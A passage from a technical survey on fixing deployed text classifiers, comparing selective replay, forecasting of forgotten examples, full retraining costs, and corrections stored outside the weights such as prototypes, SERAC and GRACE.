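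Malon and colleagues repeated the ten-example comparison with Electra, a 2020 relative of BERT that learns by spotting words that another model has replaced. The in-danger method had the best original accuracy on 7 of the 13 suites, down from 11, and the best debugging accuracy on 8, up from 6. With no ties, five equally good methods would each lead on two or three suites. The method therefore kept its advantage with Electra, but the advantage was weaker on original accuracy, which the method was mainly meant to improve.

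### Ranking examples by their loss

A method for image classifiers had used much the same idea three years earlier. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, studied models that see a stream of new data once and keep a small memory of old examples. The usual remedy for forgetting in this setting is replay, which means training on some old examples together with the new ones. Their method, *maximally interfered retrieval*, chooses which old examples to replay with each new batch:

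1. Take a trial gradient step on the new batch alone, which gives parameters $\theta^v$.
2. Draw a pool of candidates at random from the memory (50 in most of the experiments).
3. Score each candidate by how much the trial step raised its loss:

$$s(x,y) = \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta^v) - \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)$$

4. Return to $\theta$ and take the real step on the new batch together with the ten highest-scoring candidates.

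In the question-answering study described earlier, Lin and colleagues introduced a variant called *MaxLoss*, which ranks the candidates by their loss after the trial update, $\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta^v)$, without subtracting the loss before the update.

The two rankings and Malon and colleagues' rule can select quite different examples. Here are three invented ones from a two-label task:

| Correct label's probability, before → after | Rise in loss | Loss after | Change in prediction |
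|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.22 | Right both times |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.71 | Right, then wrong |
| 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.00 | Wrong both times |

Maximally interfered retrieval would replay the first example, Malon and colleagues the second, and MaxLoss the third. Only the second example's loss of probability reduces accuracy. MaxLoss has an obvious weakness here, because an example that the old model always got wrong may be mislabeled. But the in-danger rule doesn't account for how far a prediction has moved, so it wouldn't select an example that has dropped from 0.99 to 0.51 and might flip at the next step.

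In image tests by Aljundi and colleagues, replaying the examples whose loss rose most usually beat replaying random ones. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 82.1% to 87.6%. On a set of small photographs, it rose from 41.3% to 47.6% with a memory of 100 images per class, but only from 27.5% to 29.8% with 20 per class. On a harder image set, accuracy rose by only half a point, though forgetting fell by more than five points.

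The advantage was smaller on text. Lin and colleagues combined four measures of a model's accuracy into one score and compared the methods after a long series of updates. Random replay scored 68.2. As the candidate pool grew from 256 to 1,024 examples, maximally interfered retrieval fell from 69.3 to 68.1, while MaxLoss rose from 68.3 to 69.6. One of the four measures is accuracy on the original task, where the methods differed by at most about three points. The published figures are all multiples of 1/512, which suggests that the test used 512 questions, so three points would be about 15 questions.

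The size of the pool is probably a large part of the problem on text. If one original example in 300 is at risk from the fix, as in the duplicate-question task, fewer than one in six pools of 50 examples will contain any at-risk examples. Malon and colleagues don't use a fixed pool and search until they have found enough of these examples.

### Whether choosing the examples matters

Malon and colleagues did not run an important control, adding 20 random training examples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Their only fast method that uses random original examples, the KL penalty, also uses a different loss, so its lower original accuracy could come from the loss or from the choice of examples.

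Jin and Ren's experiments on single corrections come close to providing this control. They replayed three batches of eight original examples during each correction and varied only the choice of examples. The loss was the same throughout and, much like the KL penalty, trained the model to reproduce its old outputs. Correcting one error reduced BART0's accuracy on earlier tasks by 8.0% without replay, 3.9% with random replay, and 0.4% with replay of examples that the correction had actually broken. This supports Malon and colleagues' explanation for the KL penalty's weaker results, and it suggests applying a KL penalty to in-danger examples, which they did not test.

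Jin and Ren measured the damage on the same 3,600 examples from which they drew the replayed ones. BART0 initially got about 1,800 of them right, so the loss without replay was roughly 146 examples. Replaying at most 24 examples reduced the loss to about seven, so replay must have also protected many examples that they did not replay.

On FLAN-T5, a single correction did so little damage that choosing which examples to replay could help only a little. Increasing the amount of random replay didn't always help either. When Jin and Ren trained all of the model's weights, the loss rose from 0.07% with three replayed batches to 0.14% with thirty, possibly because the model overfitted the replayed examples.

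### Forecasting which examples will break

Finding the broken examples requires running the corrected model on the original data. This takes seconds for a BERT classifier, but it can take a lot of compute for a large model that needs many corrections. Jin and Ren therefore trained a second model to predict which examples a correction would break.

They began with practice corrections. Starting from the same original model each time, they fixed one error and recorded which original examples the fix broke. From these records they trained an encoder $h$, which turns an example and its answer into a short list of numbers. The forecast probability that correcting example $i$ will break original example $j$ is

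$$\hat z_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(h(x_j,y_j)\cdot h(x_i,y_i) + b_j\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The term $b_j$ is higher the more often example $j$ broke in the practice corrections, whatever the error. The product of the two encodings adds whatever is specific to this pair. Since the original examples' encodings don't change, Jin and Ren compute them once and store them. A new error then requires one new encoding and a quick multiplication for each original example. By their operation counts, this takes about 67,000 times less computation than running FLAN-T5 on all 3,600 examples. (Their text says 6,700, but the counts they list give the larger figure.)

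They compared this with two simpler forecasts. One used only how often each example had broken in practice. The other used a learned version of the formula for how logit changes carry over from one example to another. The results when they trained all the model's weights were as follows:

| Forecast based on | F1, BART0 | F1, FLAN-T5 | Accuracy BART0 lost with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in practice | 0.56 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
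| Transfer of logit changes | 0.57 | 0.41 | 2.3% |
| Encodings and frequency | 0.67 | 0.52 | 2.2% |

Replaying the forecast examples worked better than random replay (3.9%) but much worse than replaying the examples that actually broke (0.4%). Much of the forecasts' success came just from how often each example breaks, because some break under many different corrections. For errors from unfamiliar tasks, the encodings were of little use without this frequency, with an F1 of 0.35 compared with 0.46 for frequency alone and 0.50 for both together.

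Replay also helped on data that Jin and Ren never replayed. After a series of corrections, FLAN-T5 got 43.3% of separate validation examples right without replay, 43.9% when replaying random examples, 44.7% when replaying examples forecast to break, and 44.9% when replaying those that had actually broken.

In a second paper, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, replaced the encoder with a method from recommender systems. They fine-tuned language models on many tasks, one at a time, and recorded how much the loss on each original example rose. The records form a table with a row for each new task and a column for each original example. A few patterns account for most of it:

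$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k^{(i)}\,\beta_k^{(j)}$$

Here $\alpha_k^{(i)}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in task $i$, and $\beta_k^{(j)}$ is how sensitive example $j$ is to it. With a single pattern, some examples are always more fragile than others by a fixed ratio. If one example's loss has usually risen twice as much as another's, and the second's has just risen by 0.1, the forecast for the first is a rise of 0.2. One pattern explained more than half the variation in the OLMo language models, and three explained at least 69% across 85 tasks and about 140,000 examples. Newer models needed more patterns.

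To make a forecast for a new task, Jin and Ren fine-tune the model on it and measure the damage on only 30 original examples. They use these measurements to estimate the strengths $\alpha_k$ and fill in the rest of the row, then fine-tune again from the start, replaying the examples with the highest forecast damage more often. Malon and colleagues also make a trial fix, search for the examples it breaks, and start again, but Jin and Ren replace most of the search with a forecast. Their method reduced forgetting significantly compared with random replay in most settings. A version of maximally interfered retrieval did not beat random replay, and Jin and Ren again suspect that its candidate pool was too small.

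Jin and Ren found that an example's similarity to the new ones barely predicted whether a model would forget it. They tried shared words, similar internal representations and similar gradients, and none had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1 in absolute value. Aljundi and colleagues had supposed that the images most at risk look like the new ones but have a different label, as a handwritten 4 or 7 can look like a 9. For text, a maintainer can't rely on this kind of intuition to pick out at-risk examples by reading the training set.

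Both forecasting methods need records from many earlier fine-tuning runs. A team fixing one phenomenon in a BERT classifier has no reason to collect them, because the direct search is quick and finds examples that the trial fix has actually broken. Forecasting makes more sense for a team that corrects a large model often.

### Selective replay since 2025

Recent work on selective replay is mostly about language models that learn whole tasks in sequence, so it applies only indirectly to a ten-example fix. The gains over well-designed random replay are generally modest.

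In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) replay the examples that are least predictable to the model. They trained the language model T5 on 15 classification tasks in a row, including the three that Malon and colleagues used. Average accuracy at the end was 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary random replay. Much of that advantage came from how they managed the memory, which stored equal numbers of examples from each task and added them after training on that task. When random replay did the same, the gap was 0.9 points with one replayed example for every two new ones and 1.7 points with one for every sixteen, so choosing the least predictable examples mattered more when there was less replay.

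Hazard and colleagues normally measure predictability over the whole text. When they used only the loss on the label, accuracy fell to 61.2%, well below that of random replay. They think the memory filled with examples of the few labels that were hardest for the model. MaxLoss and maximally interfered retrieval also rank examples by the loss on the answer, so a maintainer who uses either on a classifier should check the mix of labels it selects.

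*MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the model retains each example from the example's loss and the time since it was last replayed, then replays the least retained examples more often. Across three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, average scores were 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with random replay at fixed intervals. Much of the method concerns when to replay, which hardly matters in a fix of three training steps.

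Replay can be very effective even when the examples are chosen at random. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), random replay reduced forgetting about threefold during LoRA fine-tuning, with no loss on the new task. Adding a weak penalty on changes to the model increased the reduction to more than sevenfold.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for easier ways to detect that an update has broken a particular answer. They compared successive public versions of several language models. On multiple-choice questions, the closest of their tasks to classification, the best single signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. But the old model's low confidence did not fully account for the broken answers, and no signal was best for every task and update.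 This suggests that a maintainer who shortens the search for examples at risk by checking only those where the old model's top two labels were nearly tied would miss some.

All these selection methods require the original data or something close to it. If the team has neither, a model that generates text can produce its own replay examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a small model that learned four number tasks, such as addition and sorting digits, one after another. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, which preserved the model's ability to do them.

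In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), 59 of the 256 training examples were for replay. With random replay, the model forgot 5.0% of the held-out answers it had previously got right and gained 0.98 points on the new task. With one form of self-generated replay, it forgot less (3.5%) but also gained less (0.49 points).

A BERT classifier can't write its own examples in this way. A team without the training set could instead run the old model on recent unlabelled inputs, treat its predictions as the correct labels, and find the inputs where the trial fix disagrees. Some of those disagreements will be errors the fix corrected, so someone would have to read them before training on them.

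## Retraining on all the data: what it costs and what it gains

The alternative to a quick fix is to add the debugging examples to the original training set and train a new classifier. Malon and colleagues tried two ways to do this. Both start from the pretrained BERT model instead of the deployed classifier and make three full passes over the original data.

*Mixing* adds the ten debugging examples to the training set and shuffles them in with the rest. *Oversampling* draws half of every batch from the original data and half from the ten debugging examples. On MNLI, the model trains on each debugging example three times with mixing and about 118,000 times with oversampling.

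The table gives debugging accuracy first, then original accuracy. The old models' original accuracy was 83.8% for inference, 91.3% for duplicate questions and 92.5% for sentiment.

| Task | Suite | Debugging accuracy before | Mixing | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "If" clause | 0.0% | 46.8% / 83.5% | 92.0% / 83.6% |
| Inference | Past participle | 0.1% | 11.4% / 83.3% | 99.2% / 83.7% |
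| Inference | Clauses joined by "or" | 0.5% | 34.4% / 83.7% | 100% / 83.8% |
| Inference | Passive | 0.4% | 79.1% / 83.5% | 86.9% / 83.7% |
| Inference | Noun phrase or clause | 0.6% | 29.8% / 83.7% | 100% / 83.3% |
| Duplicates | Order of two actions | 0.0% | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 91.1% |
| Duplicates | "Or" against "and" | 0.0% | 99.9% / 91.2% | 100% / 91.3% |
| Duplicates | Before or after a life change | 0.2% | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 91.2% |
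| Duplicates | Active and passive, people | 0.5% | 93.3% / 91.2% | 99.9% / 91.4% |
| Duplicates | Active and passive, general | 0.9% | 85.9% / 91.2% | 100% / 91.1% |
| Sentiment | "Used to, but now" | 79.3% | 90.9% / 91.3% | 73.5% / 93.1% |
| Sentiment | Negation at a distance | 44.8% | 100% / 92.5% | 100% / 92.1% |
| Sentiment | The writer's opinion against others' | 61.6% | 67.3% / 92.3% | 51.2% / 92.8% |

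### Why mixing left most of the inference errors in place

Three viewings can be enough, because intensive fine-tuning also shows the model each example at most three times. But in intensive fine-tuning the ten examples make up the whole batch, so they alone determine the direction of every step. With mixing, a batch has 48 or 64 examples (16 on each of three or four graphics processors), so one debugging example is about 2% of the batch. At most 30 of the roughly 18,000 to 25,000 steps include any debugging examples.

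The other training examples also counteract the corrections. In MNLI, about eight pairs support the word-overlap shortcut for every one that contradicts it, and adding ten corrections hardly changes that ratio.

This arithmetic can't fully explain the result, though. Ten examples are almost as scarce among Quora's 364,000 question pairs, yet mixing reached at least 85.9% on every duplicate-question suite. Perhaps less of the Quora data conflicts with the corrections.

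Some of the change in accuracy may also be due to chance, because each retraining uses a new order of examples and a new, random output layer, and so produces a somewhat different classifier even from the same data. On the "used to, but now" suite, mixing in the debugging examples lowered original accuracy by 1.2 points, which ten sentences among 67,000 could hardly have caused. Malon and colleagues did not report a retraining without the debugging examples, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from them.

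### What oversampling gained

Oversampling fixed most of the inference errors and nearly all the duplicate-question errors, with little or no loss of original accuracy. On the inference task, however, its hours of extra training brought no improvement over the in-danger method, which averaged 97.2% debugging accuracy and 83.7% original accuracy, compared with 95.6% and 83.6% for oversampling.

Oversampling lowered debugging accuracy on two sentiment suites, from 79.3% to 73.5% on "used to, but now" and from 61.6% to 51.2% on the writer's opinion, while mixing improved both. These suites contain both labels, so a model can't pass by giving every sentence that fits the template the same label. Memorization is a likely cause of the drop. Once the model is nearly certain of the ten labels, seeing those sentences again barely changes it, and the rest of the training can proceed as if they were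 exceptions.

Malon and colleagues tried no proportion of debugging examples between 0.0025% of the MNLI training data (mixing) and 50% (oversampling). Repeating each example 100 times, for instance, would bring the proportion to about 0.25%. A maintainer who has time to retrain should probably try several proportions in this range.

### The measured times

Malon and colleagues timed every method on the "if" suite:

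| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to mixing | Speed relative to oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging examples alone | 10.89 | 1,163× | 2,326× |
| $L^2$ limit | 14.74 | 859× | 1,718× |
| KL penalty | 14.79 | 856× | 1,712× |
| $L^\infty$ limit | 15.85 | 799× | 1,598× |
| In-danger examples | 25.29 | 501× | 1,001× |
| Mixing | 12,663 | 1× | 2× |
| Oversampling (estimated) | 25,326 | 0.5× | 1× |

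Mixing took about three and a half hours. The estimate for oversampling is twice that, about seven hours, because oversampling processes twice as many examples.

The differences in running time among the fast methods mean little, because most of the 11 seconds must be fixed overhead, such as loading the model. Mixing processed about 93 examples a second, and at that rate three passes over ten examples would take a third of a second.

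The paper also gives speed-ups of 720 and 60 times over oversampling, which don't come from these timings. They compare oversampling with only the search for in-danger examples, and they count passes through the data instead of seconds. Oversampling makes three epochs, doubled for the debugging examples and doubled again because training runs the model forward and then computes gradients backward, which comes to 12 units. The search only runs forward, and it covered a sixtieth of an epoch on duplicate questions and a fifth on the slowest sentiment suite:

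$$\frac{3\times2\times2}{1/60}=720 \qquad\qquad \frac{3\times2\times2}{1/5}=60$$

These figures leave out the two rounds of fine-tuning, which took 22 of the 25 seconds on the "if" suite. They also count the backward pass as the same amount of computation as the forward pass, although engineers usually estimate it at about twice as much.

The measured ratios make the quick fix look better than it would on a smaller dataset, because MNLI is large. At the same 93 examples a second, mixing on the 67,000 sentiment examples would take about 36 minutes. The slowest search, through 13,500 examples, would take under two and a half minutes, so the whole in-danger fix would be about 13 times faster than mixing, rather than 500 times.

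Newer models also take less time to retrain. *Fine-tune classifier with ModernBERT in 2025* (2024) trained two classifiers on about 15,000 prompts for five epochs, using a single graphics processor. BERT took 1,048 seconds and ModernBERT, an updated design, took 321. At ModernBERT's pace, three epochs over MNLI would take about 84 minutes. The actual time would probably be shorter, because the tutorial padded every prompt to far more than the length of most MNLI pairs.

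Speed still matters when a team wants to try out different learning rates or different choices of ten examples. In an eight-hour day, the 2022 setup could complete two mixing runs or more than a thousand in-danger fixes.

### What each method needs besides time

| Method | Original training data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging examples alone, with or without a parameter limit | None | Deployed classifier |
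| KL penalty | A few dozen inputs, without labels | Deployed classifier |
| In-danger examples | Labelled examples, from several hundred to about 13,500 in the 2022 study | Deployed classifier |
| Mixing and oversampling | The whole labelled set | Pretrained model |
| Corrections outside the model | Often none | None |

The maintainers also need some ordinary labelled examples to measure original accuracy, whichever method they choose. Full retraining also requires the original training settings and preprocessing, or the new classifier will differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the fix.

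Some teams can't keep their data. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions. Company policy restricted storing complete questions and answers, and the team had to remove personal information from what it kept. Customers of a commercial sentiment service are worse off because they have neither its training data nor its weights, so they can only correct it from outside.

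### How much of the delay is training

In NVIDIA's assistant, a language model acts as a text classifier by sending each question to one of seven specialised components. It sometimes chose the wrong one. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In three months, users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. A language model that reviewed the routing flagged 140 errors, of which 32 were real. At that rate, collecting ten examples of one kind of error would take about four weeks, even if all the errors were of that kind.

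The paper reports that the reviewing model detected errors at a rate of 77%, but by the paper's own counts, 77% of the model's flags were wrong, so a person had to check each one. For another kind of error, the team read 250 of the rejected answers by hand and found this too slow to do at scale. The final training set for routing had only about 400 examples, so the training itself was a small job.

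Labelling was also the bottleneck at Airbnb. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report that updating the models behind a customer-support system took three months when annotators labelled logged conversations. The company then had 40 support agents label suggested replies during their normal work, in about 11 cases each per day, and moved to weekly updates. Language models may shorten this stage further. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), they often match or exceed crowd workers on certain labelling tasks when the instructions are precise, though teams must keep checking them against human judgement.

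Testing and release take time too. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, examined 3,000 automated pipelines at Google that had trained over 450,000 models in about four months. Training used about 20% of the computation, while checking the data and the models used about 35%. These percentages don't measure elapsed time or the hours that people spent. Only one retrained model in four was deployed. Some of the others failed a check or were no better than the model they would have replaced.

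Corrections take time even without retraining. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a language model relevant examples along with each advertisement, so a new kind of violation requires no retraining. Google still needed days to start enforcing a new pattern. Anthropic's correction of its biology classifier, described earlier, took several weeks, and retraining was only one of the steps.

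For a classifier the size of BERT, then, training is rarely the main delay. Cutting it from seven hours to 25 seconds helps most when the team already has checked labels and can test and release a model the same day. Training time matters more for larger models. *From weeks to a day*, an undated engineering article from Airbnb by Saberidokht, compares two ways to correct a model with eight billion parameters. Retraining its full LoRA adapter takes days, while training a small LoRA patch for one bug takes less than an hour on one processor. With automated tests and a gradual release, the whole correction takes less than a day, but Saberidokht points out that this would be impossible if the tests took a day.

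### When to follow a quick fix with full retraining

A quick fix and a full retraining don't exclude each other, because a team can release the fix now and retrain later. Whether the retraining is worth it depends on its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, count staff time, data collection and the risk of releasing a new model, as well as computing. With fixed costs, they write the total over $T$ periods as

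$$C = eN\left(\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\right), \qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{eN}$$

Here $R$ is the number of retrainings, $c$ the cost of each, $e$ the cost of one error, $N$ the number of predictions per period, and $\varepsilon_t$ the expected error rate in period $t$. A retraining that lowers the error rate by $\Delta$ therefore recovers its cost after $\alpha/\Delta$ periods.

Suppose a quick fix lowers a classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point, and retraining would restore it for $2,000. If the classifier handles 100,000 inputs a day, it makes 500 more errors a day after the fix. If each error costs one cent, $\alpha$ is 2 and retraining pays off after 400 days. If each costs a dollar, it pays off after four. For the inference suites in the 2022 study, the in-danger fix hardly reduced original accuracy, so retraining would have little to restore. The case for retraining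 is stronger for the suite on the writer's opinion, where that fix reduced original accuracy to 88.5%. Mixing kept it at 92.3% but corrected fewer of the errors.

Many teams retrain anyway. Katz, in *How we knew COVID was over*, an undated article about Airbnb's forecasting models, observes that retraining usually runs monthly or quarterly by convention. If the scheduled run starts from the pretrained model, it discards any quick fix the team has made, and adding the ten debugging examples to the training data may not bring the fix back. On the past-participle suite, mixing them in corrected only 11.4% of the test pairs. The team should use the time before the next run to collect more examples, then give them extra weight in training. It shouldn't rely on random samples of logged inputs for this, because such samples can miss rare cases on which the model needs to do well, as Tobin, Le and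 Rachakonda (2022) warn in *Lecture 6*.

A team can also continue training the deployed model on a mixture of old and new data. When Zhao and colleagues did this with the part of their system that finds relevant documents, precision was 8% higher on older data and 4% higher on recent data than after training on new data alone.

Some failures are better left out of a full retraining. Katz's team updated a forecasting model early, after a large event had brought a wave of bookings. The update fitted the model to an unusual quarter, and its next two forecasts were too high. Retraining a classifier on a slogan or news story that people soon forget could cause similar errors. A quick fix suits such cases better because the team can undo it by restoring the old weights.

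Retraining becomes harder to avoid as fixes accumulate. Saberidokht cites research that found LoRA adapters could reliably learn up to a few hundred corrections, after which reasoning deteriorated and the model became overconfident. Airbnb therefore incorporates its patches into a clean retraining when the number of them in one category nears that limit.

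## Corrections kept outside the model's weights

All the fixes described so far change the classifier's weights, and a change to shared weights can alter the prediction for any input. A team can instead leave the weights unchanged and store the correction separately, as labelled examples, a small add-on model or a written instruction. The old classifier still handles every input that the correction doesn't apply to, and deleting the stored correction undoes the fix.

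The hard part is deciding whether a correction applies to a new input, which may be about as hard as classifying the input correctly.

### Comparing each input with stored examples

A network turns a text into a list of numbers, the vector $h(x)$, before its output layer scores the labels. Texts with the same label tend to have similar vectors, so a program can classify a new text by comparing its vector with the stored vectors of labelled examples. Adding an example to the store requires no training.

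*Nearest-neighbour classification* finds the $k$ stored examples closest to the input and gives it the most common label among them. *Prototype classification* first averages the stored examples of each label into one point, the prototype:

$$c_y = \frac{1}{|S_y|}\sum_{x_i\in S_y} h(x_i), \qquad p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(h(x),\,c_y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-d(h(x),\,c_{y'})}}$$

Here $S_y$ is the set of stored examples with label $y$, and $d$ is the distance between two points. The input gets the label of the nearest prototype.

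Pasunuru, Stoyanov and Bansal (2021), in *Continual Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification*, compared both methods with fine-tuning on RoBERTa classifiers. They took inference pairs from SNLI and film reviews from IMDB that annotators had edited slightly to change the correct label. In one SNLI pair, replacing "buildings" with "farms" turned an entailment into a contradiction. They kept the edited texts that the classifier got wrong and sorted them into categories by type of edit, such as substituting an entity or adding a negation. They also used six categories from ANLI, a collection of inference examples that people wrote to fool models. Each category had 10 or 15 training examples, five per label.

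Supervised contrastive learning is fine-tuning with an extra loss term that pulls examples with the same label together. The average accuracies on held-out examples of these categories were as follows.

| Method | SNLI (5 categories) | ANLI (6 categories) | IMDB (2 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8% | 29.4% | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.2% | 30.2% | 16.9% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 7.8% | 30.5% | 20.2% |
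| Memory-aware synapses | 9.5% | 30.5% | 22.4% |
| Prototypes | 45.1% | 40.5% | 89.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.9% | 41.0% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning did far worse here than intensive fine-tuning did on Malon and colleagues' template suites. The categories here are broader, and their sentences share no template. Each category also contains every label, so a model can't pass by favouring one label.

In the test of prototypes, the inputs that needed correcting were identified for the method. It used prototypes made from a category's examples for inputs from that category, and prototypes made from the original training data for ordinary inputs. Under these conditions, prototypes appear to be a great improvement, and original accuracy on SNLI stayed at 92.5%. Malon and colleagues objected to the assumption that the method can be told which inputs need correcting, and Pasunuru and colleagues acknowledge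 it in a footnote.

### What the prototypes had learned

The method depended heavily on that assumption. When Pasunuru and colleagues used the category prototypes on the ordinary IMDB test set, accuracy was 4.0%, compared with 96.0% for the old classifier, so the prototypes were reversing the old classifier's answer almost every time. This reversal also explains their success on the categories. The old classifier got 11.1% of those reviews right, so reversing its answers would score 88.9%, and the prototypes scored 88.9% on one category and 89.6% on the other.

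The SNLI result has a similar explanation. There are three labels, and the old classifier's answer was nearly always wrong on these categories. Anyone who ruled out that answer and guessed between the other two would be right about half the time, slightly more often than the prototypes were. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the category prototypes scored 8.0%, about what a method would get by always contradicting a classifier that is right 92.5% of the time. They seem to have learned little about these errors beyond the fact that the old answer was wrong. (On ANLI, ruling out the old answer and guessing would score about 35%, so prototypes may have learned something more there.)

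Suppose, for simplicity, that a sentiment classifier places reviews on a line, with ordinary positive reviews near +2, ordinary negative ones near −2 and the boundary at 0. A positive review that it misclassifies must lie on the negative side, say at −1, and a misclassified negative review might lie at +1. Prototypes made from these errors therefore fall on the wrong sides of the boundary, with the positive prototype at −1 and the negative one at +1.

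Adding the original prototypes at +2 and −2 limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Any review between −1.5 and +1.5 is still closest to one of the reversed prototypes, so the method misclassifies every ordinary review in that range while correcting the errors at −1 and +1.

Pasunuru and colleagues ran a second test in which the methods had no information about which inputs needed correcting. Each method learned the categories one after another, and a single model then classified every input. The table gives accuracy on the categories first and original accuracy second.

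| Method | SNLI | ANLI (original task MNLI) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7% / 92.5% | 30.8% / 90.3% | 11.1% / 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 20.5% / 90.6% | 34.5% / 90.0% | 32.4% / 96.0% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 18.7% / 90.9% | 35.2% / 89.9% | 26.6% / 95.2% |
| Memory-aware synapses | 5.4% / 92.5% | 31.0% / 90.4% | 12.6% / 96.1% |
| Prototypes | 43.6% / 70.9% | 33.7% / 83.7% | 54.5% / 89.7% |
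| Nearest neighbours | 7.9% / 92.3% | 30.0% / 89.9% | 9.9% / 96.0% |

With prototypes, original accuracy on SNLI fell by 21.6 points. By the break-even rule, that is worthwhile only if at least about a third of the traffic belongs to these categories. In practice the required share would be higher, because the test categories consist almost entirely of the old classifier's errors, while real traffic of the same kinds would include many inputs it already gets right.

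Nearest-neighbour voting failed in the opposite way, keeping the original accuracy but correcting almost nothing. As Pasunuru and colleagues suggest, both failures probably come from how the methods weigh corrections against original training examples. An SNLI prototype made from five corrections counts as much as one made from well over 100,000 training pairs. In nearest-neighbour voting, the 75 corrections are outnumbered by about 550,000 original examples and rarely appear among the closest.

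With one SNLI category corrected at a time and its prototypes pooled with the original ones, accuracy on the categories was only 12% to 29%, and original accuracy was 84.9%.

Fine-tuning's 20.5% on SNLI may also overstate its success. Pasunuru and colleagues trained another SNLI classifier with a prototype-based loss. Without any correction, it got about 20% of the same examples right, presumably because it makes different mistakes from the classifier whose errors they had collected. A fine-tuned model could reach a similar score by exchanging old errors for new ones.

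### Adding a gate

The obvious remedy is a gate, a component that decides whether a stored correction is relevant before using it. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, trained one as part of a system called SERAC. It has three parts besides the old model:

- a memory that stores each correction as text;
- a *scope classifier* $g(z,x)$, which estimates the probability that correction $z$ is relevant to input $x$;
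- a *counterfactual model* $m(z,x)$, which answers $x$ on the assumption that $z$ is true.

For each input, SERAC finds the stored correction $z^*$ with the highest score and then chooses between the two models:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} m(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the old model's answer. SERAC doesn't need access to the old model's internals, so the same add-on can correct several models, including one that the team can reach only over the internet.

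Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on a BERT classifier that judges whether claims are true, applying ten corrections at a time. After a correction stating that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases as of 23 March, for example, the model had to classify as true the claim that Idaho had fewer than 70 before 24 March 2020. SERAC classified 87.7% of such related claims correctly, compared with 60.1% for fine-tuning and no more than 63% for any other method. Guessing would score about 50%. On unrelated claims, however, SERAC changed 5.1% of the original model's answers, while fine-tuning changed only 0.2%.

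Most of SERAC's unwanted changes came from the gate. It correctly ignored 99.3% of claims on other subjects but only 70.6% of near misses, so a test without near misses would have made it look almost perfect. An example of a near miss is a claim about which American football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2017, which a correction about 1995 to 2018 doesn't settle.

The gate that produced these results reads the correction and the input together. Mitchell and colleagues also tested a faster gate that encodes the two separately and compares their vectors, but it did worse, with the share of changed answers rising to about 25%. The slower gate increased the time per claim from 7 to 19 milliseconds and memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes.

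SERAC also has to be trained on many practice corrections, each paired with examples of inputs the correction should and shouldn't affect, before it can handle a real one. Mitchell and colleagues built theirs from a collection of more than 400,000 pairs of evidence and claims. A team with ten misclassified reviews doesn't have that much data, but it might be able to reuse a gate that someone else has trained.

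Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, replaced the trained gate with a simple distance. GRACE stores each correction at one layer of the network, as three items:

- a *key*, the vector that enters this layer when the network reads the misclassified input;
- a *value*, a vector that replaces the layer's output and leads the rest of the network to the correct label;
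- a *radius*, which sets how close another input must come to the key for the correction to apply.

If a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE substitutes that key's stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as before. Only the value needs training, and Hartvigsen and colleagues train it for 100 gradient steps.

A new correction may fall close to an existing key. If the two have the same label, GRACE enlarges the existing key's radius instead of adding a new key. If their labels differ, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between them. For example, if the keys were 0.8 apart, both radii would be 0.4.

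Hartvigsen and colleagues applied it to a BERT classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. The classifier was trained on cases up to 1982 and was 99% accurate on documents from the following decade. Its accuracy fell to 55% on 931 later documents, partly because the rules for assigning topics had changed. They ran these later documents through the model one by one and corrected each error as it appeared.

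| Method | Accuracy on the original task afterwards | Corrected documents still right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 52% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 67% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning with replay of earlier corrections | 67% | 83% |
| A gate similar to SERAC's, trained only on the errors | 33% | 41% |
| GRACE | 81% | 82% |

GRACE had the best balance, but accuracy on the original task still fell by 18 points even though the weights did not change. The classifier keeps its original predictions only for inputs that the gate does not match to a correction, and many ordinary documents must have fallen within the radius of one. A smaller starting radius would leave more of them unaffected, but each correction would then apply to fewer new errors.

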